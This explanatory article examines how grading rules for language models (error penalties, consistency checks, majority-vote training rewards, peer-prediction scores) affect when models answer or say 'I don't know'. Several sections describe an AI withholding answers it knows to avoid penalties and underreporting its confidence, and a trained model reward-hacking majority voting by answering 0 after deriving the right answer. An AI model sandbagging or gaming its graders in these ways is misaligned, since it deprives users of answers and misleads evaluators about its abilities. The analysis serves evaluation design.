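# When "I don't know" pays: how grading for consistency or against errors shapes whether AI models answer

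## What does a grader pay for "I don't know"?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then to give useful replies. It can respond to questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers are hallucinations, which are false statements that sound right. A model can avoid a hallucination with an abstention, a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know".

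How often a model abstains depends partly on how people score it. They score models in evaluations, which compare several models' answers to the same questions, and in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model towards responses that scored well. In both, a grader turns each response into a number. The grader can be a fixed rule, a program, or a second language model that reads the first one's answers. Evaluations also influence how models behave, because developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms with evaluation scores in view, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

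### What three graders pay

A response to a factual question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. In its published specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. A grader has to assign a number to each outcome, and those numbers determine how many correct answers make up for a wrong one.

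The table shows how three graders score "I don't know". The error penalty, L, is the number of points a model loses for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

| Grader | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error penalty with free abstention | 1 | −L | 0 |
| Consistency check | 0, or a loss if it contradicts another answer | 0, or a loss if it contradicts another answer | 0 |

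Most popular AI evaluations use binary grading, which marks each answer right or wrong. Errors and abstentions both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a student who leaves a question blank gives up the chance of guessing correctly.

An error penalty makes a wrong answer score lower than no answer. The size of the penalty, L, should depend on how a mistake affects the person relying on the answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model, the "net score" gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so L is 1.

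Both of these graders need an answer key, but a consistency check doesn't. It compares a model's answers to related questions and deducts points when they cannot all be true. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50 percent. To be consistent, the model must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50 percent or more. If it says 30 percent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and anyone can tell without waiting for the tournament. The check doesn't show which forecast is wrong, so an accurate one can lose points for contradicting an inaccurate one. It also doesn't penalize false answers that are consistent with each other.

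Fluri and colleagues tested models that had to answer every question. If their check were used as a score and the model could skip questions, abstaining would score zero, as in the last row of the table, because a missing answer can't contradict another answer.

Some answers have to be graded without an answer key. People can see that a chess program won its game, but if it plays far better than any human, they cannot say whether a particular move was right. A forecast cannot be checked until the event, and a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime stays untested if a court jails the suspect. Fluri and colleagues expect more cases like these as AI systems surpass the people who check them. They connect their work to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when the truth is hard or impossible to obtain. Checking for consistency can help in these cases because a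 person who could not answer either of two questions may still be able to see that the two answers conflict.

### When answering beats abstaining

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Under an error penalty, an answer earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns p − (1 − p)L. An abstention earns 0. Answering pays better when

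p − (1 − p)L > 0.

Multiplying out gives p + pL > L, or p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L).

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold, t. Solving for L instead gives L = t/(1 − t), the penalty a test designer should set for a given threshold. A designer who wants answers only from a model that is more than 75 percent likely to be correct should deduct 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, per error. A model that is right three times out of four then earns 3 points from its correct answers and loses all 3 on the wrong one.

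| Error penalty L | Answering threshold t | Average score for answering when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The row with L = 0 is right-or-wrong grading, where a model should guess if it has any chance of being correct. In the last row, a model with an 80% chance of being right scores higher on average by saying "I don't know".

The rule is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked it out for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks. (The article is in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a reprint volume that Ashok Agrawala edited.) Chow's machine could reject a character that was too damaged to read with confidence. Each outcome had a cost: w_c for a correct reading, w_r for a rejection and w_m for a misreading, with w_m the highest and w_c the lowest.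 The machine minimizes its average cost if it accepts its best reading only when the probability that the reading is correct reaches

(w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c).

Costs are points with the sign reversed, so a correct answer worth 1 point has a cost of −1, an abstention worth 0 points has a cost of 0, and an error that loses L points has a cost of L. With these costs, the fraction becomes L/(1 + L).

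Later authors usually cite Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which presents an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the whole cost-based approach, although the 1957 article already includes the costs and the threshold. Researchers still compare new rules with Chow's. For example, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), which concerns systems that hand some cases over to an expert, proves that its rule for handing over is equivalent to Chow's.

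Notation varies between papers, which can make the same rule hard to recognize. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets a penalty c for rejection, and the system answers only when its probability p of being correct exceeds 1 − c. A rejection penalty of 0.25 gives the same threshold as an error penalty of 3, and in general c equals 1/(1 + L). The paper also notes that, in practice, the system does not need an exact estimate of p. If c is 0.2, it only needs to determine whether p is above 0.8, so it should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

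### Paying for abstention instead of charging for errors

A grader can produce the same threshold without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering then scores p on average and abstaining always scores t, so the model should answer when p is greater than t.

Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme back into the error penalty. With t = 0.75, a correct answer still scores 1, an abstention goes from 0.75 to 0, and an error goes from 0 to −3. Because every score is shifted by the same amount and divided by the same positive number, the response with the highest average stays the same. The best response to every question is therefore the same under both schemes, which Kalai and colleagues call "strategically equivalent". A model that always abstains averages 0.75 per question under this scheme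 and 0 under the error penalty, but only because the two scales have different zero points. The decision to answer or abstain depends on where the score for an abstention falls between the scores for an error and a correct answer.

A model can't use any of this unless it has information about the scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. A question that states its scoring in this way has an open rubric. The idea comes from human exams such as India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT, which have penalized errors and explained the scoring in their instructions.

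The threshold also works only if the model can judge its own chances. Suppose a model estimates p at 0.8 when it is really 0.5. At L = 3, by its own estimate, it would average 0.2 points per answer, but it actually averages −1. Something similar happened when Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA. They stated the reward for abstaining each time. At the rewards equivalent to L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero on the penalty scale, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

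### Why a model abstains

The same three words can have quite different causes, and an ordinary score sheet does not distinguish between them.

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model with no information about a birthday has roughly one chance in 365 of guessing it, so "I don't know" scores better on average than a guess under almost any error penalty, specifically any above 1/364 of a point.

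A model may also decline out of a habit left over from training. If a developer trains a model on thousands of examples in which it turns away medical questions, the model may later decline to say how many chambers the human heart has. It would get this right nearly every time if it tried, and nobody is now rewarding it for refusing.

A model may also decline to answer because declining scores better. Suppose the forecasting model has already given Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, and someone then asks it about the group stage. It could give a good estimate, but under a consistency check a second number can lose points and not gain any, while "I don't know" is safe. Strategic refusal means abstaining on a question the model could answer because abstaining scores better. "Strategic" here describes the incentive. The model need not reason about its score, since training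 that rewards abstaining can produce the behavior without such reasoning.

One way to investigate why a model says "I don't know" is to change the scoring and see how its answers change. If wrong answers lose no points and "I don't know" earns none, a model that lacked the answers will mostly give wrong ones, while a model that was holding back to protect its score will give correct ones. A model that says "I don't know" out of habit may keep saying it under the new scoring.

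Kalai and colleagues report figures that allow a rough version of this test. With no scoring rule in the question, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2 percent of the SimpleQA questions, answered 16.0 percent correctly and got 20.8 percent wrong. When the question included a note that only correct answers counted and that the model should guess if unsure, abstentions fell to 1.5 percent, correct answers rose to 21.8 percent and errors rose to 76.7 percent. The model gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, but only about 6 more correct ones, which suggests that it didn't know the answer in most of the cases where it had abstained. Some of those 6 were probably lucky guesses, and others may have been answers the model knew but did not offer by default. The totals don't show how many there were of each.

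The graders in the table also differ in which models they encourage to abstain. Under an error penalty, a model that is justifiably certain of its answer earns 1 point for giving it and 0 for abstaining, however large L is. Only a model with some doubt has a reason to abstain, though a little doubt is enough when the penalty is very large. At L = 99, a model with a 98% chance of being right would score better on average by abstaining. A consistency check gives even the certain model no points for its answer. Any grader should therefore be examined for whether the abstentions it produces come from models that lack the answer, models that learned earlier to abstain, or models that have the answer but score better by withholding it.

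## How does "I don't know" keep a record consistent?

In one consistency check, Fluri and colleagues asked language models for the probability that women would make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and separately for the probability that they would make up half or less. Exactly one of these will come true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. If a model gives 0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

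In general, a check joins two relations. P is a relation between questions, such as "the second question is the negation of the first". Q is a relation between answers, such as "the two probabilities add up to 1". The designer chooses them so that whenever P holds for some questions, Q must hold for their true answers. A model f, which gives the answer f(x) to the question x, is consistent on this check if, for all questions,

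P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Many other rules fit this form. Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer, and the predicted world record for the men's 100 meters can't get slower from one year to the next. For two events A and B, the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B. Fluri and colleagues tested two 2023 OpenAI models on all of these rules. On 175 pairs of a question and its negation, GPT-3.5-turbo missed the required sum by more than 0.2 in 52.6 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 10.9 percent. Both models broke the rule for A and B more often, with large violations in 68.6 percent of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58.8 percent for GPT-4.

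Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules and measured all violations in one unit, money. They treat a model's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet. If the prices contradict each other, a bettor can profit however events turn out, and the largest profit the bettor can guarantee measures the contradiction. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, that profit is

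−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b sum to 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold between passing and failing. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses the required sum by 0.1, but its profit is nearly six times as large because the formula gives more weight to errors near certainty.

The formula needs both a and b. If the model answers the second question with "I don't know", there is no b and so no profit to calculate. Paleka and colleagues define a forecaster as a function that gives every question a probability, so their theory doesn't cover this case. The closest such a forecaster can come to "I don't know" is to answer 50 percent to everything. They note that this would pass three of their checks, including negation. Going by the conditions they list, it would pass seven of the ten. It fails the two checks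 that multiply conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5, and the check that adds the probability of A to that of "B but not A" to get the probability of "A or B", since 0.5 + 0.5 isn't 0.5. The checks can therefore catch a forecaster that always answers 50 percent, but they can't catch one that says "I don't know" unless somebody has decided how to count that answer.

### Counting an answer that is missing

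A designer can drop every pair that contains an abstention, count it as a pass, or count it as a failure. For the Senate questions, the results would be:

| Answers to the two questions | Abstentions dropped | Abstentions count as passes | Abstentions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.1 and "I don't know" | no result | pass | fail |
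| "I don't know" to both | no result | pass | fail |

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs like this one and contradicts itself on 20 of them. It then learns to withhold one answer in each of those 20 pairs. If the designer excludes pairs with an abstention, the model's failures go from 20 in 100 to 0 in 80. If abstentions count as passes, the failures go to 0 in 100. Either way, the record now shows no contradictions, although the model's remaining answers have not changed.

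If abstentions count as passes, a model scores best by withholding an answer whenever there is any risk of a contradiction. If the designer instead excludes abstentions and reports the failure rate among the remaining pairs, withholding helps only on pairs that are riskier than the model's average. A model that keeps applying this rule can still end up answering very little, because each risky pair it drops lowers the average.

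Counting abstentions as failures removes the advantage of abstaining, but it also penalizes "I don't know" as much as a contradiction. This restores the pressure to guess that right-or-wrong grading creates. A model with no basis for a forecast about the Senate in 2035 would score better by making up two probabilities that add up to 1 than by abstaining.

Fluri and colleagues used different conventions in different experiments. For forecasts, they instructed the models to always give a single best estimate, asked each question three or six times, and took the median of the responses that contained a valid number, discarding the rest. This is reasonable for occasional formatting errors, which is what they were dealing with, but a model that abstains often would be judged only on the attempts that contained a number.

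Fluri and colleagues took another approach in their experiment on bail decisions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record, and asked whether to grant bail. The model was supposed to answer YES or NO, but the result was sometimes undecided. The researchers ranked "undecided" between granting and denying bail, so the model failed if it denied bail to a suspect but was undecided about the same suspect with a worse record.

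This choice had a large effect on the result. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, they found violations for 78 suspects, but only 10 were flips between YES and NO. The other 68 involved an undecided response. If they had dropped those responses, the violation rate would have been 0.6 percent instead of 5 percent. Under their convention, a model commits a violation if it moves between answering and abstaining in the wrong direction, but not if it is undecided about every suspect.

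### When answering pays under a consistency check

Suppose a grader has no answer key. To keep the model from falling silent, it pays r points for any answer, and it deducts V points when it catches the answer contradicting another one. Let c be the probability that it catches a contradiction. An answer then earns r − cV on average and an abstention earns 0, so answering pays better when

r > cV, or equivalently c < r/V.

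This condition depends on how likely the answer is to conflict with something else on the record. Unlike the answering threshold under an error penalty, it doesn't involve p, the probability of being correct.

With r = 1 and V = 5, a model should answer only if c is below 0.2. Suppose it once wrote that a certain bridge opened in 1931. It is later asked for the opening year in different words, and is now 99 percent sure that the right year is 1937. If there is a 30 percent chance that the grader will compare the two answers, then answering 1937 averages 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 points, so "I don't know" is better, and repeating 1931 is better still. The same model then gets a single question about a stranger's birthday. Almost nothing else in the test is related to it, so c is perhaps 0.02. A guess therefore averages 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.9 points, which is better than "I don't know" even though the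 date is almost certainly wrong.

Fluri and colleagues' work on human rights cases shows that a real system's risk of contradicting itself can differ greatly between two kinds of answer that are about equally likely to be wrong. They trained a classifier to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Then they reworded the one fact in each case that the classifier weighted most heavily, checking by hand that the meaning stayed the same. The new wording reversed 50 percent of the classifier's findings of no violation, but only 7 percent of its findings of a violation. Yet the accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that both kinds of finding were right about equally often, a little over 80 percent of the time.

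The classifier had to decide every case and lost no points for its answers. If it had been scored with r = 1 and V = 5, a finding of no violation would have averaged 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 points, and a finding of a violation 1 − 0.07 × 5 = 0.65. Under that scoring, a system that could abstain would do best by reporting every violation it found and saying "I don't know" in all other cases. Its output would show many violations and no contradictions.

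The value of c depends partly on knowledge, because people and models that tell the truth find it easier to stay consistent. If a grader asks the same question twice and the model picks at random among k equally likely answers, the two answers will differ with probability 1 − 1/k, while a model that knows the answer will repeat it. Disagreement between repeated answers can therefore be an honest reason to abstain. But repeating the question won't expose a model that makes the same wrong guess every time. When Fluri and colleagues put identical forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo four times, they found large disagreements in only 6 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent when they reworded the questions. Whether a guess gets caught therefore depends heavily on how the grader checks for contradictions.

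A more thorough search for contradictions also raises c. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board should not change the program's assessment. An algorithm that searched for positions likely to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. When a program must answer, such a search improves the evaluation with no downside. But when a model may abstain, a more thorough search makes answering riskier on every question with many related questions, whether or not the model has the answer.

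Changing r or V doesn't solve the problem. A larger r leads the model to state some of the facts it withheld, but also more guesses, and a larger V does the reverse. Neither change separates facts from guesses that carry the same risk of contradiction.

### When agreement is the only reward

One reason to want consistent models is that their forecasts may be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested several models, measuring how much each model's forecasts contradicted one another and how far they were from what later happened. For one check on conditional probabilities, the two measures had a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. However, when the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

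Some researchers go further and train models to agree with themselves. They have a model answer a question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward every attempt that gave it. This "majority vote" reward needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for problems nobody has solved. But a model that always gives the same answer also gets the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every math problem.

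Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw nearly this happen. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on science problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of 16 attempts at each problem. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps as its attempts converged on a single output. In one example from step 846, the model is asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. It correctly calculates 68.4 grams, then gives 0 as its final answer. In another from the same step, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. All attempts at each problem agreed, so both answers earned the full reward of 1.

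These examples are directly relevant to abstention because the model had worked out the answers, but the reward gave it no reason to report them. Always answering "I don't know", or any other constant, would have earned the same reward as always answering 0.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is to look at the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their reward depends on whether the steps of an attempt point towards its own final answer more than towards the other answers the model gave. This could expose the sucrose answer of 0 as long as some attempts still ended in 68.4 grams. Once every attempt ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare it with.

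Agreement training can help a model before collapse sets in, and collapse is not inevitable. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition math problems from 7.5 to 22.1 percent, while training on the true answers to the same problems raised it to 62.7 percent. Agreement between attempts rose much faster with voting than with true answers, and accuracy under voting leveled off soon after agreement reached its maximum. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics improved under majority voting.

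*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, November 2026) works out when a model's answers collapse to a single one. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward for each answer is the chance that another attempt matches it. The rewards are then also 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Training makes an answer more frequent if its reward is above the average, which is true only of the first. Its reward rises as it becomes more frequent, and this continues until the model gives no other answer.

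To counter this, developers can add exploration, which is any term in training that keeps the model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang analyze a pull of strength s towards giving all n possible answers equally often. If s is below 1/n, the model collapses, almost always onto the answer that was most frequent at the start. If s is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model ends up choosing among all the answers at random. Between these boundaries, the outcome depends on how often the model gave each answer at the start. When n is 10, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28.

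A bonus for rare answers, by contrast, can make an answer that differs from the majority score higher, if the bonus is large enough. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree and one differs. Majority voting gives the seven 1 point each and the odd one 0. The bonus adds the negative natural logarithm of each answer's share of the attempts, times a coefficient. Before the coefficient is applied, that is log 8 for the odd answer and log(8/7) for the others, a difference of log 7, or about 1.95. The odd answer scores higher if the coefficient times 1.95 is more than 1, so the coefficient must be above about 0.51.

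Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 math problems with another small Qwen model. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66 to 79 percent of the problems they counted. With a coefficient of 0.6, the share was at most 1.9 percent. At that coefficient, the bonus prevented collapse only if they added it before the training algorithm rescaled the rewards in each group of attempts.

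The bonus prevented collapse but made single attempts less accurate. They were correct 36.5 percent of the time with the bonus and 48.1 percent without it. However, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose from 56.1 to 71.0 percent. Using those correct answers would require another way to pick them out from the other attempts. Hwang and Hwang prove, for a single question, that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

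Their analysis also suggests when a model would collapse onto "I don't know". The response that is already most common on a question tends to become dominant. Qwen2.5-3B presumably rarely abstained on science problems, so training had few abstentions to reinforce. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, abstained by default on most of the SimpleQA questions, so "I don't know" is probably its most common response to many of them. Training on a majority vote that counted abstentions as answers would make it more common still, and the kind of exploration Hwang and Hwang describe would leave it the most common response.

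The habit could also spread to questions the model would otherwise answer. The theory treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. When Hwang and Hwang trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

In the math experiments, attempts without a final answer received a small fixed penalty. The penalty discourages a model from trailing off, but writing "I don't know" in the space for the final answer would count as an answer and avoid it.

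### Subtracting agreement that carries no information

Peer prediction, a field of economics that designs payments for reports nobody can verify, offers a remedy for constant answers, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 for crowd workers who judge items without an answer key. Two workers earn a point if they agree on an item both judged, because their agreement may reflect the truth. They lose a point if the first worker's judgment of a second item matches the other's judgment of a third, unrelated item, because that match can only reflect a habit of giving the same answer.

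The same formula can score two attempts by a language model. If the model always answers 0, the two attempts agree on both the shared question and the unrelated ones, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The score is also 0 if the model always answers "I don't know".

An informative answer does better. Take yes-or-no questions for which "yes" is right half the time, and let each attempt be correct with probability p, independently of the other. The attempts agree on the same question if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². On unrelated questions they agree half the time. The average score is therefore

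p² + (1 − p)² − 1/2 = 2(p − 1/2)².

At p = 0.8 this comes to 0.18 points, and at p = 0.5, a coin flip, it comes to 0. Unlike the rule with r and V, the corrected score depends on the model's knowledge, and a model that withholds it scores lower. But the formula never falls below zero, so a model that can only guess loses nothing by guessing, and the correction gives it no incentive to answer "I don't know."

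A more serious limit is the assumption that the two attempts err independently. Two attempts by the same model share its training and misconceptions, and agreeing on a popular myth scores as much as agreeing on a fact. They can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question's content. Suppose the model answers "yes" to questions with an even number of words and "I don't know" to the rest. If the questions are split evenly and abstentions count as answers, two attempts will always agree on the same question and will agree half the time on unrelated ones. The score is 0.5, well above the 0.18 for honest answers that are 80 percent accurate. Human workers would have to agree on such a scheme beforehand, but copies of one model can follow the same rule without coordinating.

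### Requiring the right answer every time

A test with an answer key can require answers to be both consistent and correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026. It has 544 easy prompts in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The strictest score counts a family only if the model succeeds consistently across its variants and over repeated attempts.

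The top five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single attempts, but they were consistently right on an average of only 85.8 percent of families. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent. The weaker models dropped much further when they had to be right every time, and one scored 80 percentage points below the share of families in which it could succeed at least some of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

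A model can't pass this exam by always answering 0, since 0 is rarely the number of mugs without steam. Answering "I don't know" shouldn't help either, because an abstention isn't a correct answer and fails a family of prompts just as an error does. This removes the reward for strategic refusal, but a model that can't make out the steam still has good reason to guess. The exam also requires a correct answer for each prompt, which is easy to supply for pictures of coffee mugs but not yet possible for questions about the Senate in 2035.

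## How is a model measured when it may decline to answer?

If a test counts declining to answer as a failure, the share of questions a model answered correctly is enough to describe how it did. If the model may decline without failing, a tester needs two numbers, how many questions it answered and how many of those answers were wrong. For example, a model that answers only five of 100 questions, all correctly, makes no mistakes but leaves 95 questions unanswered.

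Researchers call this setting selective prediction. A selective predictor combines a predictor, f, with a rule for when to use it, g. For a question x, f(x) is the system's best answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Chow's check-reading machine is an early example, with his threshold as g. A language model has no separate g, since the same program produces both its answers and its "I don't know", but testers can still describe its behavior using f and g.

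In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) credit El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with formalizing the problem of when to abstain for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The goal is to maximize accuracy on the answered questions while keeping the abstention rate within a fixed limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) proposed a solution for black-box classifiers, which people can use without seeing how they work.

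### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Let y be the true answer, let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and let E stand for the average over all questions. Then, in the notation of *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), slightly simplified,

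coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)].

These two numbers are enough to calculate a model's score under any error penalty L. Each wrong answer costs L points and also forgoes the 1 point for a correct one, so the average score per question is

coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × selective risk).

The score is above zero only if selective risk is below 1/(1 + L), which is 0.25 when L is 3.

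Selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered, whereas the error rate over the whole test divides by all the questions. A model that answers nothing has an error rate of 0, but its selective risk is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If it answers just one question, with high confidence, its selective risk will very probably be 0 too.

### A test of ten questions

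Suppose a model is given ten questions, and its chances of answering them correctly are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that its confidence in each answer equals its chance of being right. If it answers everything, it gets 6.25 right and 3.75 wrong on average, a selective risk of 0.375. If it answers only the four questions it is most confident about, it gets 0.45 wrong on average, so its selective risk is 0.1125 at a coverage of 0.4.

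The table shows what happens as the model works down the list. The last column gives the expected total score when a wrong answer loses 3 points.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Top 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 1.4 |
| Top 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.1125 | 2.2 |
| Top 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
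| Top 7 | 0.7 | 1.65 | 0.236 | 0.4 |
| All 10 | 1.0 | 3.75 | 0.375 | −5.0 |

The score is highest at four answers because the answering threshold for L = 3 is 0.75, which falls between the fourth and fifth questions. Answering only the first question gives a much lower selective risk but also a lower score, since the model skips three questions worth trying.

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the coverage–risk curve, which *A Novel Characterization* credits to El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. Here the curve rises throughout because each added question is at least as hard as the ones before. It is also the lowest curve this model can achieve, since no other choice of the same number of questions has a lower selective risk. For four questions, the minimum is 0.1125. The error penalty determines which point on the curve is best. With L at 1, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the model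 should answer at least the first six questions.

Davidov and colleagues show how far a real model can move along such a curve. They trained a small network to estimate, from a language model's internal activity as it writes a solution, the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a chosen level, the model stops and abstains. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, a Qwen2.5 model was right 43 percent of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90 percent of the problems, it was right on 91 percent of the rest, compared with 75 percent for the best rival method.

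Selective risk thus falls from 0.57 to 0.09, but the model also gives fewer correct answers. Out of 100 problems, the model that answers everything gets 43 right and 57 wrong, while the selective model gets about 9 right and 1 wrong. The user avoids 56 errors but loses 34 correct solutions. By the formula above, the selective model is the better choice if the error penalty is more than about 0.6.

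### The area under the curve

Researchers who want to compare two systems without choosing a penalty often reduce each curve to the area under it. On a finite test, this area is the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages, which is 0.188 for the ten questions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets the area as the risk a user should expect if someone picks the target coverage at random. Users seldom pick it that way. A hospital that wants very few errors would be interested in the left end of the curve, but the area covers all of it.

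*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that the area also puts too much weight on errors made with high confidence. In a small example, systems A and B each answer ten questions and get two wrong. A's errors are its most and least confident answers, while B's are its fourth and fifth most confident. One way to judge their confidence is to pair each correct answer with each wrong one and count how often the correct answer has the higher confidence. This happens in 8 of 16 pairs for A and 6 of 16 for B, so A orders its answers slightly better. Yet the area is 0.303 for A and 0.194 for B, and lower is supposed to be better.

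This is because the left end of A's curve includes only its most confident answer. That answer is wrong, so selective risk there is 1. The same error is half of all answers at the next point and a third at the one after.

The proposed replacement uses the generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions, including unanswered ones. One early error then adds 0.1 at every point on the curve instead of 1 at the first point. The new area is 0.11 for A and 0.13 for B, which ranks them correctly. This area also depends in a simple way on two familiar quantities, accuracy and the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

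Calculating either area requires an answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the model would otherwise decline to answer. Some tests collect both. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, asks for a confidence score with each answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But when a model answers some questions and replies "I don't know" to others, the tester gets a single point rather than a curve.

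### Same coverage, different questions

If the model instead answers only the first, third, fifth and seventh of the ten questions, coverage is still 0.4, as it was for the top four. But its chances of being correct are now 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so selective risk is 0.2375, more than twice as high as before. At L = 3, the expected score falls from 2.2 to 0.2.

This model withholds an answer that is 90 percent likely to be right and gives one that is 50 percent likely, so something other than confidence determines when it abstains. It may, for example, abstain when its answer could contradict an earlier one.

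Both policies produce four answers and six abstentions, so someone without the correct answers couldn't tell them apart by counting. Asking the model how confident it was might help, but a model that scores better by withholding an answer could also score better by reporting low confidence in it.

Grading against the true answers can reveal the gap between the two models, but ten questions are too few. The model that answers its top four has a 62 percent chance of making no mistakes, and the other has a 30 percent chance. On 1,000 questions with the same mix of difficulty, the first model would make about 45 errors in 400 answers and the second about 95, a difference that would be hard to miss.

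Even then, a tester who grades only the answers given can't be sure of the cause. A weaker model that honestly answers the 400 questions it is most confident about might also make 95 errors. To tell the two cases apart, the tester would also need the model's answers to the other 600 questions. If the model has been skipping questions it could answer, many of its withheld answers will be more reliable than some of those it gave, whereas the weaker but honest model's withheld answers will all be less reliable than those it gave.

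### AA-Omniscience

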